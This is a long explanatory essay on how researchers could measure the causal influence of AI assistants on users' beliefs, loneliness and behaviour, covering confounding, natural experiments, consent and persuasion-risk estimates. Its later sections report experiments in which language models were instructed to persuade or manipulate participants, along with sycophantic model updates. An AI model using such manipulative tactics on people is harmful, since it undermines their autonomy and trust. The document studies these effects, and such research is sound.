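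In the example with 1,000 people, matching on loneliness would remove the gap entirely, because heavy and light users score the same once lonely people are compared only with lonely people and the others only with each other. But researchers would need to know who is lonely. Suppose a fifth of lonely people say in a survey that they aren't. Among people who report no loneliness, heavy users would then average 35 and light users about 31, a false gap of about 4 points. Company records can be much less informative than a survey. Phang and colleagues would have liked to account for users' gender and earlier experience with AI, but they report that ChatGPT didn't collect either.

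A within-person comparison, which compares each person with themselves over time, removes the influence of traits that stay the same, such as upbringing, even if nobody has measured them. It doesn't remove the influence of a quarrel that happens in the same week as an increase in use. It can also make a general trend look like an effect of use, a weakness that *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) points out in the OpenAI and MIT trial.

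### A negative control for chatbot answers

Iannelli, who works at Scrunch AI, tested several of these remedies on data about what people do after a chatbot answers them. The data came from a commercial panel of volunteers who let it record their browsing, searches and AI use. Iannelli gives the example of someone planning a trip who opens three hotel pages, asks a chatbot which neighbourhood is safest and then runs three Google searches. That person might have run the searches anyway, so a simple analysis that credits them to the chatbot's answer could be wrong.

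The negative control was a set of "inert timestamps", moments when the same person had been browsing about as much as before a real answer but had received no answer from a chatbot. People also searched more than usual in the half hour after these moments. The increase was 76% as large as the one after real answers (95% confidence interval 64% to 88%). About three-quarters of the apparent effect therefore came from people asking questions at times when they were about to search more anyway. This figure applies only to the 4.5% of answers that followed a burst of browsing.

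Matching people on their activity over the previous 30 days hardly helped. The inert moments still reproduced 75% of the increase, because you can't tell much about what someone is doing at a particular minute from their habits over a month. A before-and-after comparison would have led to the opposite mistake. People searched even more in the half hour before an answer than in the half hour after it, so answers would have seemed to cut searching by about half.

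Comparing each answer with moments of similar recent activity worked much better. The estimated increase fell from 2.87 to 0.79 searches an hour. Inert moments reproduced only 7% of it, although that share had a wide interval (−34% to 34%). The answers may well have caused some extra searches.

Passing such a check is only weak reassurance. Iannelli simulated data in which answers had no effect but the timing of questions depended on details that the matching ignored. Matching then produced a false effect, and a check of realistic size couldn't detect the failure. An inert moment also lacks the intention that leads someone to ask a question, and logs don't record that intention. The study concerns searches rather than beliefs, and outsiders can't fully assess it because the panel's size is kept secret for commercial reasons. But the same problem probably affects personal advice, because people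 tend to ask about a relationship when something is already happening in it.

### How strong a hidden trait would have to be

Sensitivity analysis replaces the question of whether a hidden trait exists with the question of how strong it would need to be. In the simplest case,

false difference = effect of the trait on the outcome × (share of heavy users with the trait − share of light users with it)

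For loneliness in the worked example, this is 30 × (50% − 14.3%), or 10.7 points. Suppose a study has adjusted for loneliness and still finds a gap of 5 points. A hidden trait that raises dependence by 15 points would have to be 33 percentage points more common among heavy users to explain the whole gap. If the trait were a recent break-up, which 25% of heavy users and 15% of light users had been through, it would explain only 1.5 of the 5 points. That would make a causal reading more plausible, though several hidden traits could together still explain the gap.

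A similar calculation applies to the OpenAI and MIT trial, where time spent with ChatGPT had a correlation of −0.217 with the change in socialising. A hidden factor could explain all of this correlation if its own correlation with each of the two was about 0.47 in size (0.47 × 0.47 ≈ 0.22). Few factors would be that strong, though a serious change in someone's social life might be. If both correlations were 0.3 in size, adjusting for the factor would still leave a correlation of about −0.14.

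### Can dose, timing and users' own accounts support a causal reading?

Scientists established that smoking causes lung cancer without an experiment that assigned people to smoke. The smoking came before the cancer, heavier smokers had higher risks, and the association was very strong. If smokers have nine times the risk of non-smokers, a hidden trait could explain the difference only if it were at least nine times as common among smokers. Mitchell and colleagues list "no causal claims" as a limitation of field studies of AI use. This is a good default, but the smoking research shows that it has exceptions.

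A dose-response pattern, in which more use goes with worse outcomes, can appear even if the assistant has no effect. Suppose people who aren't lonely use an assistant for 5 minutes a day and score 30 for dependence, somewhat lonely people use it for 20 minutes and score 45, and very lonely people use it for an hour and score 60. Loneliness alone could produce this pattern by raising both use and dependence. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) rightly urges caution about the link between longer use and worse outcomes in the OpenAI and MIT trial.

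Zhao and colleagues provide a rare test of the pattern. A two-week break from AI reduced loneliness by about 0.10 standard deviations relative to a one-day break. If each extra minute of daily use made people lonelier, those who had used AI most should have benefited most from stopping. But the benefit did not detectably vary with earlier daily use (interaction coefficient 0.002, p = 0.965). The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.09 to 0.09, so a fairly large difference remains possible. Participants also estimated their own daily use, and the study excluded anyone who used ChatGPT for less than 15 minutes a day.

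The benefit was larger for people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over time, so stopping changes more of their lives. But people chose when to join, and those who joined early may differ from later users in age or occupation. The experiment supports the view that using assistants can make people lonelier, but it does not support treating the correlation with daily time as the effect of each additional minute.

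Knowing the order of events rules out some explanations. If a user ended a relationship before she opened the app, the assistant didn't cause the break-up. But the early stages of a problem can lead people to an assistant before the outcome appears. Iannelli mentions the equivalent in medicine, where a drug prescribed for the first symptoms of an undiagnosed disease can look like the cause of that disease.

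Users' own accounts can supply details that statistics miss. In Zhao and colleagues' study, 7.7% of comments from the two-week group described turning to other people for help or contact that the writer would otherwise have sought from AI. This makes it more plausible that assistants replace some ordinary conversations. But people are less reliable judges of the overall effect. Although 41.5% of comments described better social interactions, the writers knew they had given up AI and may have expected an improvement. Some would have reported an improvement after two weeks even if they had kept using AI.

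The three kinds of evidence are also less independent than they seem. If the hypothetical woman's relationship is getting worse, she may consult the assistant more each week. These conversations come before the break-up, and afterwards she may credit the assistant with helping her see that the relationship was failing. Dose, timing and her own account would all suggest that the assistant caused the break-up, even if she would have left on the same day without it.

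The evidence that an assistant caused an outcome is strongest when a specific part of that outcome can be traced to it. For example, some users in the study by Sharma and colleagues regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted. If a user sends Claude's draft word for word, Claude clearly influenced the wording. Whether it also caused any argument that followed depends on what the user would have written alone, since someone who was already furious might have sent something worse.

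## Which study designs could isolate the assistant's effect in live use?

Researchers can avoid most of these biases when something other than the user's choice determines who gets the assistant, or which version they get. Companies can assign people at random, while outside researchers usually have to wait for an outage, a ban or the withdrawal of a model.

### Live tests that ask about beliefs

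A company could add a survey of users' beliefs to an A/B test like the one before the April 2025 update, which didn't measure beliefs. For example, it could randomly give some users an assistant that questions one-sided stories more often and the rest the usual version. A month later, it would ask both groups the same questions about facts, politics or people in their lives. The difference between their average answers would estimate the new version's effect on those beliefs.

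Dropout is a risk here too, because people may be more willing to answer if they enjoy their version. The company can compare response rates between the groups and pay a random subset of non-respondents to answer, to see whether their answers differ from the other respondents'.

In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,983 US adults to discuss a political issue with a chatbot that presented itself as a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with them. People who met an agreeable chatbot from the opposing party became less hostile to that party. Afterward, their gap in warmth between the two parties was 5.29 points smaller than the gap among people whose chatbot shared their party and their view. The average gap at the start was 47.5 points.

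Participants' own positions on the issue hardly changed, and most of the other effects had disappeared by a second survey at least four weeks later, which 82% of them answered. A live test that asked only about policy would have found nothing, and a single survey after a month would have missed most of the effects. However, participants had only one short conversation, and daily use might sustain the effects. They also found the conversations that challenged their expectations less satisfying, so a company that chose between versions by their ratings might well have rejected the ones that reduced polarisation.

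### Holding a feature back for months

A test of a few weeks will miss influence that builds up slowly. A long-term holdout group is a small random share of users who don't receive a feature, such as memory, for months or years after everyone else has it.

Facebook has kept a random 0.5% of its users free of advertising for years. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues surveyed 53,166 people with and without ads for *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (2024), and found no significant difference in how much the two groups valued access to Facebook. An AI company could survey a holdout group about beliefs in the same way, but none appears to have published such a study.

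The key assumption is that the holdout group differs from other users only in lacking the memory feature. People without memory might switch to a rival assistant that has it or paste their history into each new chat, which would make the measured effect too small. They might also quit at a higher rate, so the company needs to survey everyone it originally assigned, including those who left. The company will probably also replace the underlying model several times during the year, so the estimate will be an average over several versions of the assistant.

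### Encouraging people at random

A company can't make people use an assistant heavily, but it can encourage a randomly chosen group to do so, for instance with notifications or a free trial of a feature. Researchers can then estimate the effect of heavy use even though many people ignore the encouragement.

Suppose that 20% of people become heavy users without encouragement and 30% do with it. A month later, the encouraged group's average opinion score is 0.3 points higher. The estimated effect of heavy use is

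difference in average opinion / difference in share of heavy users = 0.3 / (0.30 − 0.20) = 3 points

Out of every 100 people, 20 would have been heavy users with or without encouragement, and 70 would not have been either way. Encouragement changed nothing for these 90, so the other ten must account for the whole difference. An average difference of 0.3 points across 100 people is 30 points in total, or an average of 3 points for each of the ten.

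The calculation assumes that the company chooses at random whom to encourage, and that the encouragement changes how many people become heavy users. It also assumes that the encouragement affects opinions only by turning people into heavy users and doesn't make anyone use the assistant less, and that one person's use doesn't affect another person's opinion.

Even a small violation can make the estimate badly wrong because the formula divides by a small number. Suppose the notification itself moves everyone's opinion by 0.1 points, perhaps because it praises the assistant's accuracy. Heavy use then accounts for only 0.2 points of the difference, and its true effect is 2 points, but the formula still gives 3. The same error arises if encouragement leads light users to chat a little more without becoming heavy users, since the formula counts any resulting change in their opinions as an effect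 of heavy use.

The notifications can also distort the result by annoying some users. Suppose they turn 15% of people into heavy users, which raises each person's opinion score by 2 points, and irritate another 5% into giving up heavy use, which doesn't change their opinions. The average opinion score rises by 0.3 points and the share of heavy users by 10 percentage points. The formula again gives 3 points, although nobody's opinion moved by more than 2.

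Even when every assumption holds, the estimate of 3 points applies only to people whose use the encouragement changed. It doesn't cover the 20% who would have been heavy users anyway and who may be at greatest risk.

*Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a similar experiment at Alibaba, which gave a random selection of its customer-service agents access to an AI assistant. Random assignment let the researchers estimate the effect of having access and, separately, the effect of using the assistant. The assistant improved speed and customers' impressions of the service, but it didn't clearly help resolve their problems.

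### How many people a test needs

Influence on a common belief could be important for society but too small for most studies to detect. Suppose half of all users agree with a statement, and a new version of the assistant raises this to 50.5%. With 100 million users, that is 500,000 people. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

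people, where *p* is the share who agree and *d* is the difference. With *p* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.005, this is about 157,000, or roughly 160,000 per group.

An encouragement design needs a much larger sample. If only a tenth of each group changes its use and those people shift by half a percentage point, the average shifts by 0.05 points. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so detecting a difference one-tenth as large takes 100 times as many people, or about 16 million per group.

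Real effects can be as small as half a point. *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) tested an election-day message on Facebook that showed people which of their friends had voted. The message raised turnout by 0.39 percentage points, based on public voting records.

Researchers need a smaller sample if they also ask people the same question before the test, because they can then subtract much of the variation unrelated to the assistant. If the earlier and later answers have a correlation of 0.9, the required sample falls by about 81%, from 157,000 to about 30,000.

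Low response rates push the number back up. If 5% of users answer a survey, the company has to invite more than 3 million people per group to get 157,000 answers. A tiny difference in who responds could then produce the whole result. Suppose opinion is evenly split in both groups and the response rate is 5%, except among people in the new-version group who agree, where it is 5.1%. Measured agreement in that group would be 50.5%, even though nobody had changed their mind.

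### Releasing a feature in stages

Companies often release a feature in some countries before others. Researchers can then use difference-in-differences, as Wang and colleagues did with Reddit comments. This method subtracts the change in an outcome in countries that don't yet have the feature from the change in countries that do. It assumes parallel trends, meaning that the outcome would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the feature.

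*Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) applies the method to Change.org, which gave users in the United States, Great Britain and Canada an AI writing tool eleven weeks before users in Australia. The study found that access to the tool changed the petitions people wrote but not how well the petitions did. The researchers expect use of other AI tools, such as ChatGPT, to be similar in all four countries, so it should not bias the comparison. But a built-in tool adds less for someone who already writes petitions with ChatGPT, so the study measures the effect of this tool, not of AI writing in general.

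The parallel trends assumption would fail if one country held an election during those eleven weeks. A large sample of users would help little, because a million Americans all experience the same election. The uncertainty depends more on the number of countries, here only four, than on the number of users.

When an assistant is released in stages, using countries that already have it as the comparison can make a positive effect look negative. Suppose an assistant raises an opinion score by 1 point in its first six months in a country and by another 2 points in the following six. Country A gets it in January and country B in July. Between July and December, the score rises by 1 point in B and by 2 in A. A researcher who used A as the comparison would wrongly conclude that the assistant lowered the score in B by 1 point. Comparing B only with countries that don't yet have the assistant avoids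 this error.

If a company releases a product to almost everyone at once, no country is left to serve as a comparison. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) therefore compares words instead of people. It uses a synthetic control, a weighted mix of words that ChatGPT neither overuses nor underuses, to estimate how often speakers would have used the words ChatGPT overuses if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. The method assumes that the release didn't affect the comparison words, which the paper identifies as the hardest assumption to satisfy because ChatGPT could in principle shift the whole language. Beliefs would be even harder to study this way, because it is difficult to name a belief that an assistant couldn't have affected.

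### Age and usage limits

A rule with a sharp cut-off can separate very similar people into those with access and those without. Character.AI, for example, announced in October 2025 that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended chat. Someone aged 17 years and 11 months is probably much like someone who has just turned 18, except that only the second person may use the chat. Regression discontinuity fits a trend on each side of the cut-off and measures the jump between them:

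score = *a* + *b* × (age − 18) + *τ* × (1 if 18 or over, otherwise 0) + error

Here *b* is the ordinary change in the score with age, and *τ* is the estimated effect of gaining access. If the trend in loneliness scores reaches 40 just before users turn 18 and starts at 43 just after, *τ* is 3 points. Researchers usually let the slope differ before and after age 18.

The key assumption is that nothing else relevant changes at the cut-off. But at 18, people in many countries can also vote and sign contracts, and many leave school at about that age. Teenagers can also lie about their date of birth, and a surplus of accounts with a stated age just over 18 would be a warning sign of this. The method also measures effects only for people aged about 18 and only soon after they gain access, so it would miss a habit that takes a year to form.

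Most usage limits don't allow a similar comparison. If an app cuts people off after 50 messages a day, those who sent 49 stopped by choice, while those who reached 50 may have wanted to continue. The two groups therefore differ in their desire to keep going, which researchers want to hold constant. A better rule would depend on past behaviour that people can no longer change. For instance, a company could send reminders to take breaks to everyone who sent more than 500 messages last month, without announcing the cut-off beforehand. Users who sent 495 and 505 messages would then be very similar.

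### Outages

Outages can help isolate the assistant's effect because users don't choose when they happen. In *Does generative AI facilitate investor trading?*, Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) studied eight major ChatGPT outages between February and August 2023. Trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange was about 6% below average during these outages, according to Singapore Management University, where two of them work. They conclude that a significant number of investors use ChatGPT in ways that affect their trades. They also found that AI-assisted trading made share prices more informative in the long run, so this influence wasn't necessarily bad.

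The design assumes that whatever caused the outage didn't also affect the outcome directly. A fault at a cloud provider, for example, might take down both ChatGPT and the apps that people use to trade. Researchers can check for this by looking at an outcome that the assistant shouldn't affect.

*AIDA* (Wu, 2026) provides such checks. Wu compiled a registry of 5,868 outages and other incidents at 30 technology providers and compared it with records from Ethereum, a public blockchain on which automated programs trade. On the day of an eight-hour disruption to AI coding services, about a third fewer accounts than usual released new trading programs. Programs already running kept trading as before, and programmers released other kinds of software at the usual rate. This suggests that people use AI to write trading programs but the programs don't depend on it once running.

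The evidence is more mixed than this summary suggests. During hours when OpenAI's services were down, releases of new trading programs fell to 0.68 times the normal rate (95% confidence interval 0.48 to 0.94). When Wu included outages at all AI companies, the rate was 0.96 times normal (0.67 to 1.38), which shows no clear effect, possibly because few of these programmers use the smaller companies' models. Forced sales of borrowers' collateral also seemed to fall by three-quarters during outages, but when Wu compared 75 outages with the same hours one day earlier, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

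Outages are better suited to studying reliance than belief. The 709 disruptions that Wu considered most relevant to software developers lasted 3.6 hours on average, and a user who wants relationship advice can wait that long. The effects of past use also persist during an outage. Wu cites research on customer-support agents who had used an AI assistant for several months and kept working faster when it went down. Similarly, someone persuaded by an assistant in May will still hold that belief during an outage in June, so comparing the two dates would show no effect.

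### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority forced ChatGPT offline there for about four weeks in April 2023. A ban this long gives habits more time to change, and people in other countries provide a comparison group.

Two studies of programmers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, reached different results. *Beyond Code* (2025) estimates that the productivity of Italian users fell by 8.7% immediately after the ban. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found no systematic effect on total activity. It did find that programmers affiliated with an organisation became less likely to publish finished versions of their software, but found no such change among unaffiliated programmers. The two studies don't strictly contradict each other, because they measured different things over different periods.

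Some Italians kept using ChatGPT through virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country. *Beyond Code* points out that this dilutes the estimate, because the average includes people who never lost access. If 20% of the programmers used a VPN, an average fall of 8.7% would imply a fall of about 10.9% among the rest (8.7 / 0.8).

The ban also coincided with Easter, when people in different countries take different days off. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) checks for such seasonal differences by repeating its comparison for two weeks in April 2022, when there was no ban.

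The study that comes closest to measuring beliefs concerns financial analysts, whose forecasts are stated beliefs about a company's future. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025) found that the ChatGPT ban made analysts' forecasts less accurate, and that its negative effects were larger among those whose earlier reports looked more like AI-assisted work. This suggests that ChatGPT had improved the forecasts. But forecasts are professional judgments with a right answer, so the result doesn't show whether ChatGPT changes anyone's political or personal opinions.

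### When a company takes a companion away

In February 2023, after a separate order from the Italian regulator, Replika stopped its AI companions from taking part in erotic role-play worldwide. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit. Users wrote about 24 positive and 23 negative posts a day before the change, and 60 positive and 141 negative posts a day afterwards. The share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points, but had fallen by 1 point over the same weeks of 2022.

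The sudden timing makes it very likely that the change caused the anger and sadness on the forums. It is less clear how the average user felt, because posts more than tripled and people with nothing to complain about had less reason to write.

Withdrawal also measures the effect of losing an assistant, while most people want to know how having one affects users. Regular coffee drinkers often get a headache when they stop, but this doesn't show that coffee prevents headaches in people who never started. Likewise, distress over a lost companion is evidence of attachment, but it doesn't show whether having the companion made people happier or changed what they believed.

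When Replika reversed the change in March 2023, it let people who had signed up before 1 February restore their old companion. That cutoff allows a better comparison than the one De Freitas and colleagues used. With the company's records, a researcher could use regression discontinuity to compare users who joined just before that date with those who joined just after, since nobody signing up could have known that the date would matter. These users would have had little time to become attached, though, so the result might not apply to someone who had used Replika for years.

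OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o in August 2025 caused a similar reaction. One user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which compares Japanese and English posts, wrote, "I cried all morning." *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) found that some users had lost a tool they had built their work around, and that many resented having no choice. Its analysis covers 1,482 posts from only 381 accounts over nine days, according to The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events*. The model's later return isn't a natural experiment, because users chose whether to go back to it.

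De Freitas and colleagues later studied both events together. According to *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026), they combined 54,861 posts with seven surveys of 1,452 people in total and found more negative language, more talk of loss and a greater wish to have the old version back.

In *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) listed 30 changes to AI companions and assistants, including the sycophantic GPT-4o update, and analysed about 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from the periods around 19 of them. To allow for wider trends, they also tracked forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa. On average, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by about 10% when a change took effect. The odds of suicidal language rose by about 12%, although the 95% interval included no change. Loneliness rose more when the company gave users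 no help with the transition, such as a way to export their conversations.

These averages probably overstate the effect of a typical change. Except when users lost access altogether, Do and colleagues included an event only if news reports or other records showed that users had reacted badly. They acknowledge that this may overrepresent controversial changes.

Studies of real events have therefore mostly measured behaviour or mood:

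| Event | Study | What it measured | Type of outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT outages, 2023 | Cheng and colleagues | Share trading | Behaviour |
| AI outages, 2025–26 | Wu | New trading programs and live trades | Behaviour |
| Italy's ban, 2023 | *Beyond Code* | Programmers' output | Behaviour |
| Italy's ban, 2023 | *The impact of generative AI on information processing* | Accuracy of analysts' forecasts | Professional judgment |
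| Replika's change, 2023 | De Freitas and colleagues | Tone of Reddit posts | Expressed mood |
| GPT-4o's withdrawal, 2025 | *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* | Content of posts on X | Attachment and views of the product |
| 19 changes to companions and assistants | Do and colleagues | Signs of distress on Reddit | Expressed mood |

### What experiments on social media found

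Researchers have already run large experiments on beliefs inside live products, but on social media rather than AI assistants. Before the 2020 US election, academics worked with Meta to study volunteers on Facebook and Instagram and surveyed them about their opinions.

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that replaced users' usual feed with posts in chronological order. Over three months, users with the new feed spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content, but their political attitudes did not change significantly. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. It compared people paid to leave Facebook or Instagram for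 six weeks with people who left for only one. Staying away reduced political participation, mostly online, but had almost no effect on polarisation.

These results suggest that a large change in what people see doesn't necessarily change what they think, but they don't show that social media has no effect on politics. Partisan opinions were probably hard to change just before a bitter election, and people who left Facebook still lived among friends who hadn't. An assistant that answers a personal question may have more influence than a feed of posts, especially when the user has no firm opinion.

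The experiments also depended on Meta not changing the ordinary feed. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues found in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024) that the company had introduced temporary measures during the study that reduced the amount of untrustworthy news on Facebook. The comparison group therefore saw an unusual version of the feed. An AI company would create the same problem if it updated its model during a trial.

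### Should users have to agree?

Unlike the volunteers in the 2020 studies, the people in an earlier Facebook experiment were not asked for their consent. For one week in January 2012, Facebook hid some of the positive or negative posts in the feeds of 689,003 people. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reported that people who saw fewer positive posts then used fewer positive words in their own posts, a difference of about one word in a thousand.

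Facebook argued that users had agreed to research when they accepted its data policy. After a public outcry, the journal that published the study added a statement of concern that the company might not have fully followed the principles of getting informed consent and letting people opt out.

Like the critics, Phang and colleagues think that people should have to opt in to experiments on their emotional well-being. Yet AI companies routinely test new versions on users without their knowledge. The opt-in phase that OpenAI promised after the April 2025 update would add to these tests rather than replace them.

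Many people object when a company gives each of two versions to half its users and compares the results. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) found in 16 studies that people often considered such a test inappropriate even when they would have accepted either option for everyone. Defenders of routine testing find the objection odd, because the company may release either version to all its users without asking them.

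This defence is convincing when the company has good reason to consider both versions acceptable. It is much weaker when researchers suspect that one version makes people dependent or confirms their delusions, because they would be exposing people to a likely harm in order to measure it. Surveys of belief add a privacy problem, since the company would have a record of its users' politics alongside their private conversations. A reasonable compromise would be to allow routine, independently reviewed tests of changes meant to make an assistant safer, and to require explicit consent for any test likely to increase a known risk.

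Requiring consent brings back a selection problem. Random assignment among volunteers still gives an unbiased estimate of the effect on those volunteers, but they may differ from other users. Suppose an assistant raises dependence by 5 points in the 10% of users who are vulnerable and has no effect on anyone else, so the average effect is 0.5 points. If 4% of ordinary users volunteer but only 2% of vulnerable users do, vulnerable users make up about 5% of the trial and the estimated average effect is 0.26 points. If 8% of vulnerable users volunteer instead, perhaps because they are more interested in the subject, the estimate is 0.91 points.

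A company can correct for differences between volunteers and other users better than outsiders can, because it can compare the two groups' past usage and give more weight to types of users who rarely volunteer. But past usage won't reveal every relevant difference. Someone who has just agreed to an experiment on emotional dependence may also hesitate to open the app at midnight. Researchers can reduce this effect by asking for consent to a range of possible tests over the coming year without saying when each one will start. They can then explain afterwards what they did.

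## What can deployment data contribute to an assessment of persuasion risk?

Usage logs can show how many people have a conversation with an assistant that might persuade them. Controlled experiments can show how much such a conversation changes people's views and how long the change lasts. Until companies publish live experiments on users' beliefs, researchers have to combine these two sources to get a rough estimate of an assistant's total influence on opinions. That influence is one part of persuasion risk, the danger that AI systems will change people's beliefs or behaviour in harmful ways, whether or not anyone intends it.

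*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) points out that a message has to reach voters before they can accept it. Most experiments measure only whether people accept the message, because the researchers pay them to read it or to talk with a chatbot.

### Multiplying exposure by effect

In its simplest form, the estimate is

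people still persuaded after a month = users × share exposed × effect of exposure × share of the effect that remains

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) estimates the last two terms experimentally. Across three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, participants discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them, while a control group had no persuasive conversation. Everyone rated their agreement with statements about the issue from 0 to 100, before and after. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. In the average condition, participants ended 9.4 points closer to the model's position than the control group did. In a follow-up a month after the first experiment, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

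For a purely illustrative calculation, suppose an assistant has 1.2 billion users and argues for one side of an issue with 1% of them. The conversation raises the share who agree with that side by 1 percentage point, and 40% of this change remains after a month:

1,200,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.40 = 48,000 people

| Input | Value | Where it could come from | What is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 1.2 billion | Company records | How many people have several accounts |
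| Share exposed | 1% | Usage logs | How often an ordinary assistant takes a side, and with how many different people |
| Effect of exposure | 1 point | Experiments | The effect on people who chose to have the conversation |
| Share remaining | 40% | Follow-up surveys | What happens after the first month, and whether further conversations renew the effect |

Of the inputs, only the 40% is close to a measured value. The total is proportional to each input, so it would fall to 4,800 if the assistant took a side with 0.1% of users instead of 1%. The calculation also assumes that all the conversations push users in the same direction.

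The experimental results don't translate directly into numbers of people persuaded. An average shift of 1 point on a scale from 0 to 100 could mean that everyone moved by 1 point, or that one person in a hundred went from complete disagreement to complete agreement. The choice of measure also affects how long persuasion seems to last. Chen and colleagues tested a chatbot that argued for letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower college fees that US states charge their residents. Five weeks later, 57% of its effect on people's average answer to three immigration questions remained. The share of people who supported the lower fees rose by about 13 percentage points immediately after the conversation, but only about 5 points of that increase, or 38%, remained at the follow-up.

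### From paid conversations to chosen ones

The effect of exposure is the most uncertain input, because nobody has measured it in ordinary use. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners what share of a campaign video's effect in a survey experiment would remain if the video ran as an online advert that viewers can't skip. The median answer was 14%, and the answers ranged from 1% to 60%. If the same range applied to a conversation that moves people by 10 points in an experiment, the effect in ordinary use would be between 0.1 and 6 points, and the total in the illustration would be between 4,800 and 288,000 people. The experts were judging adverts, so their answers can't establish the range for chatbots.

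Such assumptions can decide a study's result. Chen and colleagues estimate that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with adverts. They assumed that adverts keep only 1% of their experimental effect, the lowest of the experts' answers, while chatbots keep all of theirs. With the experts' median answer of 14%, adverts would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, much less than chatbots.

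People may also avoid the kind of conversation that persuades them. Chen and colleagues showed 8,253 people on Meta's platforms an advert offering $1 to talk to a chatbot, and 73 of them, or 0.9%, wrote at least two messages. When they compared transcripts, participants recruited through a survey platform seemed more persuadable or more willing to engage than those from Meta. Hackenburg and colleagues also doubt that many people would sustain a long, demanding political discussion with an AI outside a survey.

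A company can use its assistant's logs to measure how many users bring up politics, how long they keep discussing it and how often the assistant takes a side. It then wouldn't have to guess users' exposure from an experiment that attracts strangers through advertising.

However, people who choose to start such conversations may react differently from people whom a researcher assigns to have them. Suppose exposure shifts the average user by 1 point, but the people who discuss politics with an assistant are mostly committed already and shift by only 0.2 points on average. The estimate in the illustration would then be 9,600 people instead of 48,000. If they are mostly undecided voters who want advice and shift by 3 points, it would be 144,000. Researchers can partly correct for this difference by giving more weight to participants whose age and opinions resemble those of the users in the logs,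 but they can't reproduce a user's reason for asking.

An ordinary assistant's answers are probably also less persuasive if they are more balanced than those in the experiments, although users may trust them more.

### Do manipulative cues predict persuasion?

A company could estimate influence from its logs alone if the wording of a conversation showed how persuasive it was. In Google DeepMind's study of harmful manipulation, Akbulut and colleagues tested a version of this idea by comparing two ways of instructing Gemini 3 Pro to argue for one side. They told the model to use specific manipulative cues with one group of participants, while with the other they didn't mention the cues and told it not to deceive anyone.

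The researchers counted eight kinds of cue, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, false urgency and attacks on an outside group. They used a language model to find the cues and limited the count to conversations about public policy, because they had checked the model's judgments only on that subject. The cues appeared in 30.3% of Gemini's responses when it had instructions to use them and in 8.8% when it didn't.

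The cues were more than three times as common in one AI group as in the other, but belief change on public policy did not differ significantly between the two. This doesn't prove that the extra cues had no effect. People in both groups were more likely to change their beliefs than the control group, who read information cards. Results on other topics were mixed. Instructing the AI to manipulate made people more likely to strengthen an existing belief about investments and more likely to reverse a preference between health supplements. Overall, AI persuasion worked best in finance and worst in health, and results from India usually differed from those in the UK and the US.

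Individual cues weren't consistently associated with persuasion either. Participants were less likely to move towards Gemini's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it attacked other people or encouraged doubt about the participant's surroundings. These correlations don't show the effect of each cue, because Gemini may have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting, which would make guilt look ineffective even if it was slightly persuasive.

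A company that counts cues in its logs could greatly reduce the count without changing its influence on users. In the policy experiments, the cue rate was 30.3% in one group and 8.8% in another, which is 71% lower, but belief change was not detectably lower in the second group. The count is still useful as a measure of the assistant's conduct. Logs are a better source for it than simulations, because cues were more frequent in the artificial dialogues that Akbulut and colleagues generated than in conversations with real participants.

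Work by Hackenburg and colleagues suggests that the number of checkable claims in a conversation is a better predictor of persuasion. Differences in this number accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion between their experimental conditions. But many users want conversations full of facts, so a monitor that flagged such conversations would mostly flag good answers.

Looking only for false claims wouldn't work well either. In fact-checks, 81% of the models' claims were rated accurate. The most persuasive settings tended to produce more errors, but the errors don't seem to be what made them persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

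Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change a participant's mind. Using it to choose replies made openly available models 2.3 points more persuasive, so its predictions were at least partly accurate. A company could run a similar predictor over its logs to find conversations that are likely to persuade. The company would first have to check the predictions against the opinions of ordinary users, because the model was trained on conversations between paid participants and assistants that were trying to persuade them.

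### When every conversation looks normal

A reviewer can identify some harms from a single transcript, such as when an assistant tells a frightened man that his neighbours are spying on him.

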